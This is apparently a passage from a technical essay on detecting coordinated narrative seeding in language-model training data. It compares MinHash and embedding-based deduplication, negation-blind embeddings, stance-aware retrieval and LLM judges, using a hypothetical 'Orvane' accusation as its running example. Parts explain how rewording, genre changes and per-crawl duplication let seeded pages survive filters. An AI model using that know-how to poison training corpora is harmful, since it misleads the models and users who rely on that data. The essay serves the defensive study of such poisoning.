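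Silcock and colleagues tuned the settings for MinHash on a separate day of newspapers. It then reached an adjusted Rand index of 73.7, where 100 is a perfect clustering. Computing the exact overlap of every pair raised the score only to 75.0, so most of the error came from comparing wording rather than from MinHash's approximation. An embedding model they trained on labelled pairs scored 91.5, and adding a slower model that processes both articles together raised this to 93.7.

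Most of the embedding model's advantage over hashing came from extra training on examples of the duplicates it had to find. Before that training, the model scored only 70, slightly worse than hashing, so these results don't make a case for embeddings in general.

NEWS-COPY is also a poor substitute for data from a seeding campaign. Its copies differ because scanning software misread letters and editors shortened articles, not because anyone rewrote them to disguise their origin. The annotators also labelled separately written articles about the same event as different, so a model trained on those labels learns to keep such articles apart. A narrative detector has to group two Orvane pages even if different people wrote them from scratch.

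### Why a lower threshold doesn't solve the problem

If true copies can have a similarity of 0.23, someone building a detection system might accept pairs with less in common. For a larger collection of ten million newspaper articles, Silcock and colleagues used 15 bands of 2 numbers each, which gives a pair with that similarity a 56% chance of being compared.

Shorter bands make the program compare many more unrelated pairs, which vastly outnumber true ones. Ten million articles make 50 trillion pairs. Suppose a typical unrelated pair shares 1% of its shingles. With 14 bands of 8 hash values, the program would almost certainly compare none of these pairs. With 15 bands of 2, it would compare 0.15% of them, or 75 billion pairs.

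In the experiment, hashing put an average of 11.55 articles in each duplicate cluster, compared with about 6.3 in the hand-labelled data, probably because false matches had joined separate stories together.

A builder can check the candidates and discard those that share too little text. But the cutoff for that check also has to be low to keep the rewritten copies, so it lets through pages that share only a quotation, a legal notice or a template. When Silcock and colleagues applied their newspaper settings to RealNews, a set of about 13 million online articles, hashing found 40 times as many duplicate pairs as the embedding model, many of them false.

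After a switch to ten-word sequences and a threshold of 0.8, hashing put just 81,994 articles in clusters, compared with 902,019 for the embedding model. Even under this strict setting, 44% of the sampled duplicates that only hashing found were false, compared with 20% of those that only the embedding model found.

Some datasets produce false matches even at ordinary thresholds. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, contains machine-written prompts that often follow the same pattern and differ in one important detail. Its builders rejected MinHash because it could delete prompts with different meanings. It could delete the Orvane denial for the same reason.

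### Tests on machine-written paraphrases

Newer evidence comes from research on test contamination. Developers try to remove public test questions from their training data, because a model that has seen them will score too well. They usually search for matching word sequences, so they miss reworded questions, just as they would miss a reworded accusation.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write five paraphrases, with completely different wording, of each task in MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. They also produced new versions of problems from other tests. They then compared several ways of recognising that a rewritten problem matched its original.

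In most cases, the cosine similarity of embeddings separated the matching pairs better than shared words or shared two- and three-word sequences did. Those measures are looser than the five-word shingles in many MinHash pipelines, so MinHash would probably have done worse. However, the comparison doesn't give MinHash's recall on these paraphrases. Political text is also easier to reword than programming tasks, which contain technical terms that are hard to replace.

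*DecomposeRL* (2026), a project that trains models to check claims, used MinHash with a threshold of 0.7 on short factual statements. It caught near-duplicates but missed paraphrased pairs, so the researchers added a second pass with embeddings.

Spiesberger and colleagues also searched real training data for semantic duplicates of test problems. They embedded 1% of the pretraining data for Olmo 3, the open model whose pipeline the first section described, and all the data used to finetune it into an assistant. For each problem, they took the 100 closest texts from each dataset and used language models to judge whether any was a duplicate.

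Olmo 3's developers had tried to remove test material from its training data, but 77.5% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, and every MBPP problem still had at least one duplicate there. When the researchers checked only the closest match for each CodeForces problem, they found duplicates for 28.4%, so a search that stops at the nearest neighbour would miss most of the affected problems.

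The 77.5% figure counts related problems, not just paraphrases. Under the instructions for judging CodeForces matches, two problems were related if practice on one could help with the other, for example because they shared a key insight. Few Orvane investigators would count two pages as the same narrative on that basis. Some of the contamination was exact copying. At least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in another test, ZebraLogic, appeared word for word in the finetuning data, where even a simple hash could have caught them. That part reflects how the developers used their filters rather than rewording.

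The missed copies can still affect a model. Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3 on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were rewritten murder mysteries. The model then solved 66.4% of the original mysteries, compared with 51.2% after training on clean examples alone. For logic puzzles, paraphrases helped much less than exact copies did.

### What developers run today

Technical reports from 2026 describe much the same tools. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which covers a small Chinese and English model, describes one MinHash pass over tens of billions of documents, followed by a search for repeated strings. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) also combines MinHash with exact matching of passages.

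Some teams look for duplicates within only part of the corpus at a time. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model designed to run on phones, removed duplicates separately within each crawl. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a set of Portuguese models, did the same for Common Crawl but compared documents across the whole collection when it used existing datasets. If a page stays online for a year, removing duplicates within each crawl can leave one copy per crawl, which gives someone seeding a narrative repetition without any rewriting.

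Research on MinHash mostly makes it faster or reduces the storage it needs. Khan and colleagues replaced the table of bands with Bloom filters, compact records used to check whether an item has probably appeared before. On 39 million academic papers, this made the process 12 times as fast and used one-eighteenth of the disk space, with nearly the same accuracy. *FOLD* (2026) speeds up comparison for corpora that keep growing. It still looks for shared shingles, and its developers present it as a complement to methods that compare meaning.

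A few pipelines add a stage that compares documents by their embeddings. After MinHash had cut the *CuraWeb* corpus from 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion, an embedding stage removed another 19.4%. The builders found two main kinds of leftover duplicate: pages that fill one template with different values, such as tax calculators for different states, and repeated crawls of pages that had changed slightly. They do not list retold stories as a kind of duplicate they found.

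Duplicate removal also does not stop text planted in comment sections. When Graf and colleagues added a document-level duplicate filter to their simulated pipeline, just as many pages with planted comments survived. This kind of filter compares whole pages, and a comment may be a small part of a page.

Alrashed and Orabona treat some duplication as a sign of quality. They build a high-quality subset from documents that appear in at least two independently filtered corpora, reasoning that more than one team has already judged them worth keeping. Models trained on the Arabic version did better than those trained on the best single source. But a fluent propaganda page that appeared in two of the corpora would also be included, because the teams' filters mostly check form and language.

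The November 2026 *Beam Model Technical Report* describes one of the most thorough deduplication systems. Reflection's developers applied a single process to all their pretraining data, and its MinHash and edit-distance stages removed 52.6% of the tokens in the web portion. The program measures the edit distance between two candidate documents in tokens and, if they are close enough, removes the one from the less trusted or lower-quality source. To save time, it sometimes skips the full check for very long documents and highly repetitive groups.

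The edit-distance stage makes the system more precise, but it can only reject pairs that MinHash has proposed. It also favours pairs with similar wording even more, because it takes word order into account. Measured in whole words, the light Orvane paraphrase is one edit away from the seed and the denial is three. The free paraphrase is only 13 words long but is 12 edits away.

For most data, Reflection's developers remove a document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in a test question. They look for paraphrases only for competitive-programming problems, where they also compare embeddings and have a language model review whether a training solution would solve the test problem with only mechanical changes.

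## Removing semantic duplicates with embeddings

Two pages that tell the same story in different words should have similar embeddings, so a developer can look for them by comparing embeddings instead of shingles. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, described a way of doing this that is cheap enough for a web corpus, and many later systems follow it. It has four steps:

1. A model computes an embedding for every document.
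2. A method called k-means splits the embeddings into *k* partitions. It places *k* centre points, or centroids, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. Within each partition, a program computes the cosine similarity of every pair of documents.
4. If a pair's similarity is above a chosen threshold, the program treats the two documents as duplicates. It keeps one document from each group of duplicates and deletes the rest.

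Abbas and colleagues worked mostly with images. They deleted half of a set of 440 million captioned pictures, and a model trained on the rest lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on a standard image test. They also tried the method on C4, a cleaned web corpus. Small language models trained on 80% of its text did as well as models trained on the 96% that a word-matching method kept.

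Neither test checked whether the deleted items were copies. A model can still score well after many original pages are deleted, so these results are weak evidence of precision.

### What partitioning saves and what it misses

A billion documents make about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. If k-means splits them into 50,000 equal partitions, each has 20,000 documents and about 2 × 10⁸ pairs. Comparing documents only within their own partition therefore takes about 10¹³ comparisons in total, 50,000 times fewer than comparing every pair.

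Assigning a billion documents to 50,000 partitions takes 5 × 10¹³ comparisons with centroids, five times as many as comparing the pairs within partitions. For *n* documents and *k* partitions, the total is *nk* + *n*²/2*k* comparisons, which is smallest when *k* = √(*n*/2), or about 22,000 here. In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) cite a similar rule of thumb, that *k* should be roughly the square root of the number of points. They reduced the work further by fitting 11,000 centroids to a random 100 million of their 600 million documents.

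Real partitions are uneven, which increases the number of pairs to compare by a factor of 1 + *c*², where *c* is the standard deviation of the partition sizes divided by their mean. One partition with 1% of the billion documents would have 5 × 10¹³ pairs, five times the total for equal partitions. Abbas and colleagues found one cluster with about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag and another with about 318,000 placeholder icons for missing images. The full table of similarities for a partition of 300,000 items has 90 billion entries, so programs compute it in pieces. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes using the method on training videos and computing the table in blocks of 256.

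Large groups of copies also distort the partitions around them. Tirumala and colleagues found that dense regions of templated web pages, such as advertisements for Nike shoes, attracted centroids and left fewer for everything else. To fix this, they ran SemDeDup once and then partitioned the remaining documents again.

After that, D4 deletes the documents closest to the new centroids, so it removes documents for being typical even if they have no duplicates. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining documents needed 20% fewer training steps to reach the same quality. But this kind of selection always made models worse at predicting ordinary web text.

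Partitioning causes a different problem, because the program never compares copies in different partitions. An embedding reflects genre as well as subject, so a seeder who retells the Orvane story as news reports, forum posts and short fiction may spread it over many partitions. If the pages fall into 30 partitions, at least 30 copies survive, whatever threshold the builder chooses.

Larger partitions separate fewer copies but take longer to search. Abbas and colleagues varied the number of partitions, *k*, from 10,000 to 70,000, and accuracy on the image test changed by only about half a point. This shows the choice hardly affects a model's general quality, but the test doesn't measure how many copies each setting missed.

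A program can also search neighbouring partitions, but it then has to fetch more vectors. In *On Storage Neural Network Augmented Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025), a search method for partitioned image embeddings had to fetch about 2,100 vectors per query to find the true nearest neighbour 90% of the time. It needed 3,600 for 95% and 11,500 for 99%.

### Choosing an embedding model

Abbas and colleagues found that replacing their image-embedding model with one trained on different data made no difference to the final accuracy. For text, the choice of model can matter a great deal. *CuraWeb*, from the Chinese company Meituan, compared four embedding models on pairs of web pages with similarities from 0.90 to 1.00, using GPT-4o to label whether each pair was a duplicate.

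Over 40% of the matches from the jina-v3 model were false even at high similarities, because it gave too much weight to how a page began. The developers chose EmbeddingGemma-300m, which has 300 million parameters, over a Qwen3 model with 4 billion because EmbeddingGemma's similarity scores tracked the labels most consistently. A similarity threshold is only useful if higher scores mean fewer errors.

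Many embedding models give too much weight to a page's opening. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) tested eight models and found that inserting irrelevant text at the start of a document lowered its similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than inserting the same text at the end. In *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), whole texts embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had a similarity of 0.87 to their opening segments on one dataset, but only 0.75 to their middles and 0.73 to their ends. Two Orvane pages with different introductions might therefore get a lower similarity score than two unrelated pages with the same site header.

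Long documents make this worse, because many models accept only a few hundred words at a time. *ManufactuBERT* (Armingaud and Besançon, 2025) split such documents into chunks of 512 tokens, embedded each chunk and averaged the embeddings. Averaging gives the end of a page about as much weight as the beginning. But a short passage in a long page has little effect on the average, so this approach works best when the whole page is about the story.

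### Which copy to keep

From each group of duplicates, SemDeDup keeps the document least similar to its partition's centroid. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) incorrectly describes it as keeping the most similar one. When Abbas and colleagues instead kept a random duplicate or the one most similar to the centroid, accuracy on the image test barely changed.

Other systems choose which duplicate to keep by quality or fairness. The Cosmos developers kept the video with the highest resolution. The survey describes a variant that keeps the example most similar to the least-represented group in its partition, so that deletion doesn't mainly remove examples of minorities.

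Embeddings often place a denial close to the accusation it denies. If deduplication puts both in one group, it keeps only one of them, and the choice of which to keep can decide which side of a disputed claim a model learns from.

### Setting the threshold

Abbas and colleagues chose their thresholds to reach a target dataset size, trying two values on 10% of the partitions and then interpolating. Armingaud and Besançon set a maximum distance of 0.15, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.85. Together with MinHash, this removed about 80% of their 21 million pages on manufacturing.

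Someone looking for reworded narratives needs to know how many of the matches are correct. On C4, strict similarity thresholds matched pages built from one template with a place name changed, while looser thresholds also matched shoe advertisements that shared no template. There is no general rule for choosing a threshold between these to detect narratives, and a threshold that works for one embedding model may fail for another.

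A builder can find a suitable threshold by labelling examples:

1. Run the comparison and sort the pairs into narrow bands of similarity, such as 0.95–0.96.
2. Draw perhaps 200 pairs from each band.
3. Have people or a strong language model judge whether both pages make the same claims. The Orvane seed and its denial should count as a false match.
4. Calculate the share of false matches in each band, and set the threshold at the lowest similarity where that share is still acceptable.

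With 200 pairs, a measured error rate of 37.5% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many labels. To estimate the error rate for everything above the threshold, the builder has to weight each band by its number of pairs, since lower bands usually have far more.

A random sample of pairs can be misleading because a cluster of 300,000 copies contributes 45 billion pairs, so nearly every pair in the top similarity band might come from one template. Drawing documents first, then one match for each, and limiting how many come from any one partition gives a more varied sample.

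These labels measure only precision. To estimate recall, a builder can add paraphrases of known pages to the corpus and count how many the program matches with their originals.

### Requiring more than one match

In *CuraWeb*, the largest groups of template pages had hundreds of thousands of documents, and in the most extreme group, 99.96% were duplicates. Across the whole corpus, however, 37.5% of matches were false even at embedding similarities of 0.99 to 1.00, so the developers replaced the single similarity threshold with a scoring rule.

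| Cosine similarity | False matches, judged singly | Points per match | False matches under the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 37.5% | 8 | 28.03% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 34.8% | 7 | 21.89% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 42.2% | 6 | 23.13% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 54.5% | 5 | 29.70% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 65.8% | 4 | 35.49% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 71.6% | 3 | 34.45% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 85.0% | 2 | 44.37% |

The program works through each partition in batches. Within a batch, it removes any document that is extremely similar to an earlier one, and the remaining documents become leaders. It then compares the leaders with the unprocessed documents and adds points to a document for each leader it resembles, according to the table. A document that reaches 10 points counts as a duplicate. One match adds at most 8 points, so removal by points requires at least two matches, such as two at 0.95.

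The developers argue that a page is unlikely to collect several false matches if the errors are independent. But a page that wrongly matches one tax guide because of shared vocabulary will probably match others too. That may be why the error rate in the top band fell only to 28%. If errors were independent, two matches from that band would both be false about 14% of the time.

The rule removes a page that has five matches at 0.90, even though 85% of such matches are false when judged individually. But two close retellings with no other neighbours can both remain. The rule therefore removes pages most readily on subjects that many people write about, whether or not anyone coordinated the pages. The published pseudocode also appears to let leaders in the same batch be scored against one another, so anyone implementing the rule should check that a group can't lose every copy.

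The embedding stage removed about 1.55 billion pages. Even at the lowest error rate in the table, about 340 million of those deletions would have been mistakes. The developers wanted the rule to spare technical pages, which often share specialist vocabulary, but science and technology pages fell from 25.1% of the corpus before this stage to 19.5% after it. By those figures, the stage removed about 37% of technical pages and 13% of all others. Some of the technical pages removed were probably template calculators and reference sheets, which the developers did want to remove.

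Models trained on the corpus did better with the embedding stage than without it. But a developer who wants varied text can tolerate a false positive rate that may be unacceptable to someone deciding which opinions to remove.

### Why a threshold that works on a sample fails at full scale

A page in a larger corpus has more potential neighbours, so its nearest one is likely to be closer. Kazdan and colleagues also measured this effect. They used EmbeddingGemma-300m to embed about 190 million educational web pages from which other developers had already removed near-duplicates. They then drew random subsets of 10,000 to 100 million pages, found each page's nearest neighbour and calculated the gap between them (1 minus their cosine similarity).

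If embeddings were spread evenly over a space of *d* dimensions, the average gap for *N* pages would shrink in proportion to *N*^(−2/*d*). With *d* at 20, a corpus a hundred times larger would have gaps 37% smaller. The measured gaps followed a power law like this in subsets of up to about a million pages, but shrank much faster than the law predicts in subsets of more than 10 million. For a corpus of 44 million synthetic pages, the faster shrinking began at about a tenth of that size.

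A similarity threshold that produces few false matches in a small random sample can remove a much larger share of non-duplicate text from the full corpus. Suppose the similarity of any two unrelated pages has the same small chance *p* of exceeding the threshold. In a corpus of *N* pages, the share with at least one false match is then about 1 − *e*^(−*pN*). If that share is 1% in a sample of a million pages, it rises to 63% in a corpus of 100 million. Real pages vary, so the increase would be less regular, but the share would still rise.

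Kazdan and colleagues did not label the pairs they found, so some of the close neighbours may be retellings that a detector should catch. Others are probably independent pages on popular subjects.

A random sample also leaves out most of the true copies. If a builder samples 1% of a corpus that has 1,000 Orvane pages, about 10 remain, which form 45 pairs instead of 499,500. It is safer to partition the full corpus first and label pairs from whole partitions, as Abbas and colleagues did when they estimated how much data a threshold would leave, because the builder then sees each page with all its real neighbours. The builder has to repeat the labelling as the corpus grows.

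### What it costs

According to NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Curator, its data-preparation toolkit, semantic deduplication needs GPUs for both embedding and clustering. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* instead removes duplicates by hashing and edit distance, and runs on ordinary CPU machines. Its developers accepted some false positives to make it fast enough to run regularly as new data arrived.

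Embedding uses most of the compute. Tirumala and colleagues used about 888 A100 GPU hours to embed 400 billion tokens with a 125-million-parameter model, while clustering took about a day on one 96-core CPU machine. The shorter training run saved 4,300 GPU hours, which more than offset the compute the method used.

At the same rate, ten trillion tokens would take about 22,000 GPU hours. A 300-million-parameter model would need roughly 53,000 GPU hours, or about $107,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. This is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but a developer trying several embedding models would have to pay it for each one.

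Some embeddings take much less computation because they combine stored vectors for word fragments instead of running a full language model on each text. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SemHash, a program that used such embeddings to remove duplicates from 1.8 million Wikipedia text records in 83 seconds on a CPU. These embeddings largely ignore word order, so they are likely to be worse at separating claims that use the same words.

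The embeddings also take up storage. At four bytes per number, a 768-number embedding takes about 3 kilobytes, so a billion documents need about 3 terabytes. Shortening EmbeddingGemma's output to 128 numbers saves five-sixths of that space, but Kazdan and colleagues found that pages crowd together sooner in shorter embeddings.

### Corpora that keep growing

A builder who adds a new crawl every month doesn't have to repeat the whole process. The simplest approach is to assign each new page to an existing partition and compare it only with the pages there. Adding 100 million pages to the billion in the earlier example takes about 7 × 10¹² comparisons with centroids and older pages, while the original run took 6 × 10¹³.

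As the corpus grows, the old centroids gradually become a poor fit. Pages about a chatbot launched last month may end up concentrated in a few partitions that k-means created before the chatbot existed. *FOLD* notes that using a partitioned index for a growing corpus requires either searching more data each time or rebuilding the partitions periodically.

*FOLD* instead links each document to its nearest neighbours in a graph and searches by following the links, so new documents can be added at any time. It compares shared shingles, but the same kind of graph can store embeddings. Such graphs can need a lot of memory. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) built a similar one as a test, and it exceeded the paper's limit of 900 gibibytes before reaching 450 million documents. Each document's signature in that graph took 512 bytes, and a 768-number embedding is six times as large.

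Their own system, PUFFER, has processed more than 30 billion documents and needs only 128 bytes of disk space for each. It is this compact because it looks up exact matches between MinHash bands in sorted lists. Exact lookup doesn't work for embeddings because two similar embeddings are rarely identical.

Each change of embedding model normally means embedding the whole corpus again, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable. *Cost Scales with Change, Not Corpus Size* (2026) proposes updating the existing index instead, but tests the idea only in a small synthetic pilot.

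Incremental systems also tend to keep whichever copy arrives first. If a seeder publishes the Orvane story before anyone else writes about it, the system keeps the seeder's page and rejects later independent accounts that resemble it. PUFFER can remove a withdrawn dataset from its index in two milliseconds to about six minutes, but this doesn't restore documents it rejected for resembling the withdrawn ones. To recover them, the builder has to reprocess the affected releases.

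## Telling a shared claim from a shared topic

Two pages that contradict each other often have more similar embeddings than two pages that make the same claim in different words. A cluster of similar embeddings is therefore a set of candidates to check, and anyone who assumes its pages are all copies may delete the wrong ones.

### Why embeddings group texts by subject

Developers train most embedding models for search. They collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a page that answers it, and adjust the model until each pair gets similar embeddings and mismatched texts get different ones. For a query *q*, its matching document *d*⁺ and other documents *d*ⱼ, a simplified version of the training loss is:

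*L* = −log [ *e*^(*s*(*q*, *d*⁺)/*τ*) / ( *e*^(*s*(*q*, *d*⁺)/*τ*) + Σⱼ *e*^(*s*(*q*, *d*ⱼ)/*τ*) ) ]

Here *s* is cosine similarity, and the constant *τ* sets how much the closest wrong documents count. The loss falls as the query becomes more similar to its match and less similar to the other documents.

What the model learns depends on which pairs developers count as matches. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes generating about 150 million pairs with a language model, many of them queries and relevant documents. *GigaEmbeddings* (2025) pairs titles with passages from sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, while *LLM2IR* (2026) pairs two excerpts from one document. These labels record relevance, not agreement. Someone who asks a search engine whether Orvane shares messages with insurers wants to see both the accusation and the denial, so training moves the embeddings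 of both closer to that of the question, and therefore closer to each other.

Developers also add hard negatives, which are documents that resemble the query but don't answer it. The Qwen3 recipe drops a negative from the loss if it is more similar to the query than the correct match is, by a margin of over 0.1, since it may be a relevant document with the wrong label. That makes sense for search, but it could also drop a denial that is closer to the query than the accusation is.

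### What happens to the denial

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives an example in which people rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as nearly equivalent. The BGE-large model gave the two sentences a similarity of 0.89, but gave the first sentence and its negation 0.94. Of nine models, eight scored the negation higher than the paraphrase and one scored them equally.

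Across many such pairs, eight general-purpose models placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time on average. When people had rated two sentences as only roughly similar, the negation was closer in 52% of cases. Adding "not" to a long sentence can have even less effect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes a sentence about Fulbright grants that had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with two harmless extra words, and 0.98 once one of them was negated.

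Suppose the Orvane texts behaved like the polar bear sentences, with a similarity of 0.94 between the seed and the denial and 0.89 between the seed and the paraphrase. Merging pairs above 0.92 would group the seed with the denial and leave out the paraphrase. If the program then keeps only the seed from that group, the corpus has two accusations and no rebuttal. Lowering the threshold to 0.88 would add the paraphrase to the group but keep the denial, and no threshold would group the seed with the paraphrase without also including the denial.

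In a cluster of 1,000 accusations and 50 denials, a page kept at random would be an accusation 95% of the time. Over many clusters, random choices would roughly preserve the balance between the two sides. But denials tend to repeat the accusation's wording, so they are grouped with it, while free paraphrases of the accusation are more likely to be left out of the cluster.

In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested nearly the same situation. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of people's written opinions on public questions twice, once with the same opinion in new words and once with the opposite opinion in mostly the same words. BGE-large placed the matching opinion closer to the original in only 6.3% of 875 cases. The best of the four models, sentence-T5-XL, did so in 48.3%, about the same as guessing.

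The same models did better than chance, at 58–65%, on opinions that people had written themselves. Blair and colleagues say this is because people who agree also tend to use similar words. A seeder deliberately breaks that link by rewriting a story, so a detector that works on ordinary text may fail on a campaign.

### Training embeddings to separate the sides

A detector that already has a claim to look for can search for just the pages that support it, or just those that reject it. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested this with queries that combined a claim with an instruction such as "Find statements rejecting". Of the arguments that the base Qwen3-Embedding-8B model returned, 39.7% were about the right claim but on the wrong side. Adding an off-the-shelf reranker, a slower model that processes the query and each result together,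 cut this only to 38.5%.

Next they fine-tuned the embedding model on examples that each contained a query, an argument on the requested side and an argument on the other side of the same claim. On held-out data from the training set, the wrong-side share fell to 2%. Applying the same reranker to the tuned model's results raised it back to 35.3%, so a standard component can undo most of the improvement.

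Tuning also made the model return more arguments that had the right stance but were about another claim. Their share rose from 5.6% to 12.9% on a set of arguments written by GPT-5, and from 12.3% to 32.4% on a small set about brain tumour treatments. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse. They think it happened because every wrong answer they chose for training was about the right claim, so training favoured stance at the topic's expense. When they deleted words from the queries one at a time, the claim's words accounted for 75% of the change in similarity before tuning and 64% after.

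To address this, they changed the wrong answers so that a third had the wrong stance, a third were about the wrong claim and a third were wrong in both ways. They also replaced half of the wrong-stance arguments with versions that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote by reversing an argument's stance with as few changes as possible. These versions accept the argument's facts but deny that the facts support the claim. A model could learn to separate ordinary opposing arguments by incidental vocabulary because they shared only 9% of their words, compared with 59% for the rewritten pairs.

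On a larger test set from outside the training data, the off-topic share was 11.7% after the original tuning and 7.8% with both changes. On the tumour set it was still 27.8%, more than twice the untuned model's share. The remedy also failed on weaker models. Instructor-XL's wrong-side share rose from 17.5% to 31.4% with the mixed wrong answers.

This approach needs a known claim to put in the query. A builder who doesn't yet have one might use embeddings trained on matching claims instead.

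### Adjusting embeddings that already exist

Re-embedding ten trillion tokens with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $2.8 million, assuming the previous section's rates and that cost grows with model size. Other methods adjust the stored embeddings at almost no cost.

Cao compared sentences with their paraphrases and negations to find which numbers in an embedding help tell a paraphrase from a negation, then gave those numbers more weight. On a hard test that mixed negation with antonyms, where guessing gets 33%, this reweighting raised the average accuracy of eight embedding models from 59% to 74% with 200 training examples.

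Blair and colleagues used people's votes on statements to fit a separate linear map for each topic. Each map combines an embedding's numbers into a shorter list. The maps raised sentence-T5-XL's accuracy on the rewritten opinions from 48.3% to 81.1%. In one example, the base model gave an opinion a similarity of 0.87 to its opposite and 0.82 to its paraphrase. After mapping, the scores were −0.74 and 0.99. A map fitted on about 50 labelled comparisons from a topic beat a model that the researchers had tuned for all topics.

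A builder could use such a map as a stance classifier inside one cluster, to label which pages take the same side. However, pages on the same side may make different claims. For example, the same voters would probably support both "Orvane passes messages to insurers" and "Orvane should be banned".

### Testing whether each text implies the other

An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Extracting and filtering paraphrases by bridging natural language inference and paraphrasing* (2021) counts two sentences as paraphrases if each implies the other. This rule excludes the Orvane denial, which contradicts the seed, and the privacy tip, which has no bearing on whether the seed is true.

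But the rule can also exclude real copies. The free Orvane paraphrase mentions "the firms that insure you", while the seed mentions only insurance companies in general, so the seed doesn't strictly imply the paraphrase even though the paraphrase implies the seed.

*Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) reports that, in a corpus labelled by people, 94% of pairs of texts that implied each other were paraphrases. However, only 64% of the paraphrase pairs implied each other, and in another 28% only one text implied the other. *BALAR* (2026) uses a looser rule that accepts one-way implication as long as neither direction is a contradiction. On the 2022 corpus, this rule could have found up to 92% of the paraphrases, but only 52% of the one-way pairs were paraphrases. The looser rule suits a first search for a narrative, since retellings usually add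 or drop details.

### Asking a language model

A language model can judge any pair if the prompt defines a match correctly. Fact-checking research often uses a definition that is wrong for this purpose. *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Instruction-following LLMs for Claim Matching* (Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga, 2025) counts two claims as a match if the same evidence can settle both, so "the sky is blue" matches "the sky is red". By that standard, the Orvane denial matches the seed.

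Their best setup used Gemini 1.5 Flash and reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 97.2%. But they made the non-matching pairs by pairing posts with fact-checks of other claims, so a program that recognised only topics might also have scored well. In their follow-up, *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (2025), one of the most successful prompts had the model judge whether two statements described the same "event, topic, or idea". A prompt for detecting narratives should instead have the model judge whether a page asserts a particular claim, and should include a page that denies the claim as an example of a "no".

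Price doesn't reliably predict how well a model judges whether two texts match. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often models agreed with people on whether two answers matched, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Qwen 3.6 Plus and a GPT 5.4-mini setup both scored 0.92, at $0.17 and $0.75 per million input tokens respectively, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.40 at $0.10. Whole pages are probably harder to judge than these short answers.

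The figures below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The last row assumes 1,000-token pages at the Qwen 3.6 Plus price and excludes output tokens.

| Method | Result | Cost of use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-weighted embeddings | 74% correct on hard negation | Almost none | Many errors remain |
| Linear map for one topic | 81% correct on rewritten opinions | About 50 labels per topic | Separates sides rather than claims |
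| Fine-tuned embeddings | 2% on the wrong side | Embedding the corpus again | More off-topic results |
| Two-way entailment | Up to 94% precision and 64% recall | Two model runs per pair | Misses copies with changed details |
| Language-model judge | Kappa of 0.40 to 0.92 | About $0.34 per 1,000 pairs | Depends on the model and prompt |

### Using the cheap test first

A builder can combine these methods so that the ones needing the most computation process only a few pages. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a system that reuses stored answers when a new question means the same as an old one. The system compares embeddings first, then runs stricter checks, starting with those that need the least computation. In a test with 200 questions, embeddings alone would have accepted all 146 false matches, but the later checks rejected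 them all.

Embedding similarity should therefore be used to rule pages out, not to confirm a match by itself. Even then, it may not save many language-model calls. *Featurized-Decomposition Join* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) tested an existing method that sends only unclear pairs to a language model. When matching police records about the same incident, that method still sent about 80% of the pairs. The paper's own method extracts details such as dates and places from each record once, compares those details cheaply, and uses the language model only on likely matches. Across six datasets, it cost about half as much on average.

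For a narrative detector, a sensible order is:

1. Group pages by embedding similarity with a loose threshold, and delete nothing yet.
2. Read a sample from each group and write its main claim as one sentence. If the group contains several claims, write one sentence for each.
3. Use an entailment model or a linear map to test each page against the sentence, and set aside the pages with clear results.
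4. Give the unclear pages to a language model.
5. Have people check a sample of the results, including the clear ones.
6. Treat only the pages that assert the claim as copies, and keep the denials out of any later deletion.

Judging each page against one sentence, instead of against every other page, saves far more money than choosing a cheaper model. At the Qwen price, judging every pair in a cluster of 1,000 pages would cost about $170, while judging each page against one sentence would cost about 18 cents. For 300,000 pages, the costs would be about $15 million and $54.

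The cutoffs for "clear" also affect one another. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) runs a small model on extracted evidence, then on the full document, and sends whatever remains unclear to an expensive model. It chooses the cutoffs for both small-model stages together, looking for the lowest cost that keeps disagreement with the expensive model within a limit. People still need to check a sample because this doesn't correct the expensive model's mistakes.

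### When one claim becomes several clusters

Embeddings can also place pages that make the same claim far apart. If retellings in different genres form several clusters, anyone looking at a single cluster will underestimate the size of the campaign.

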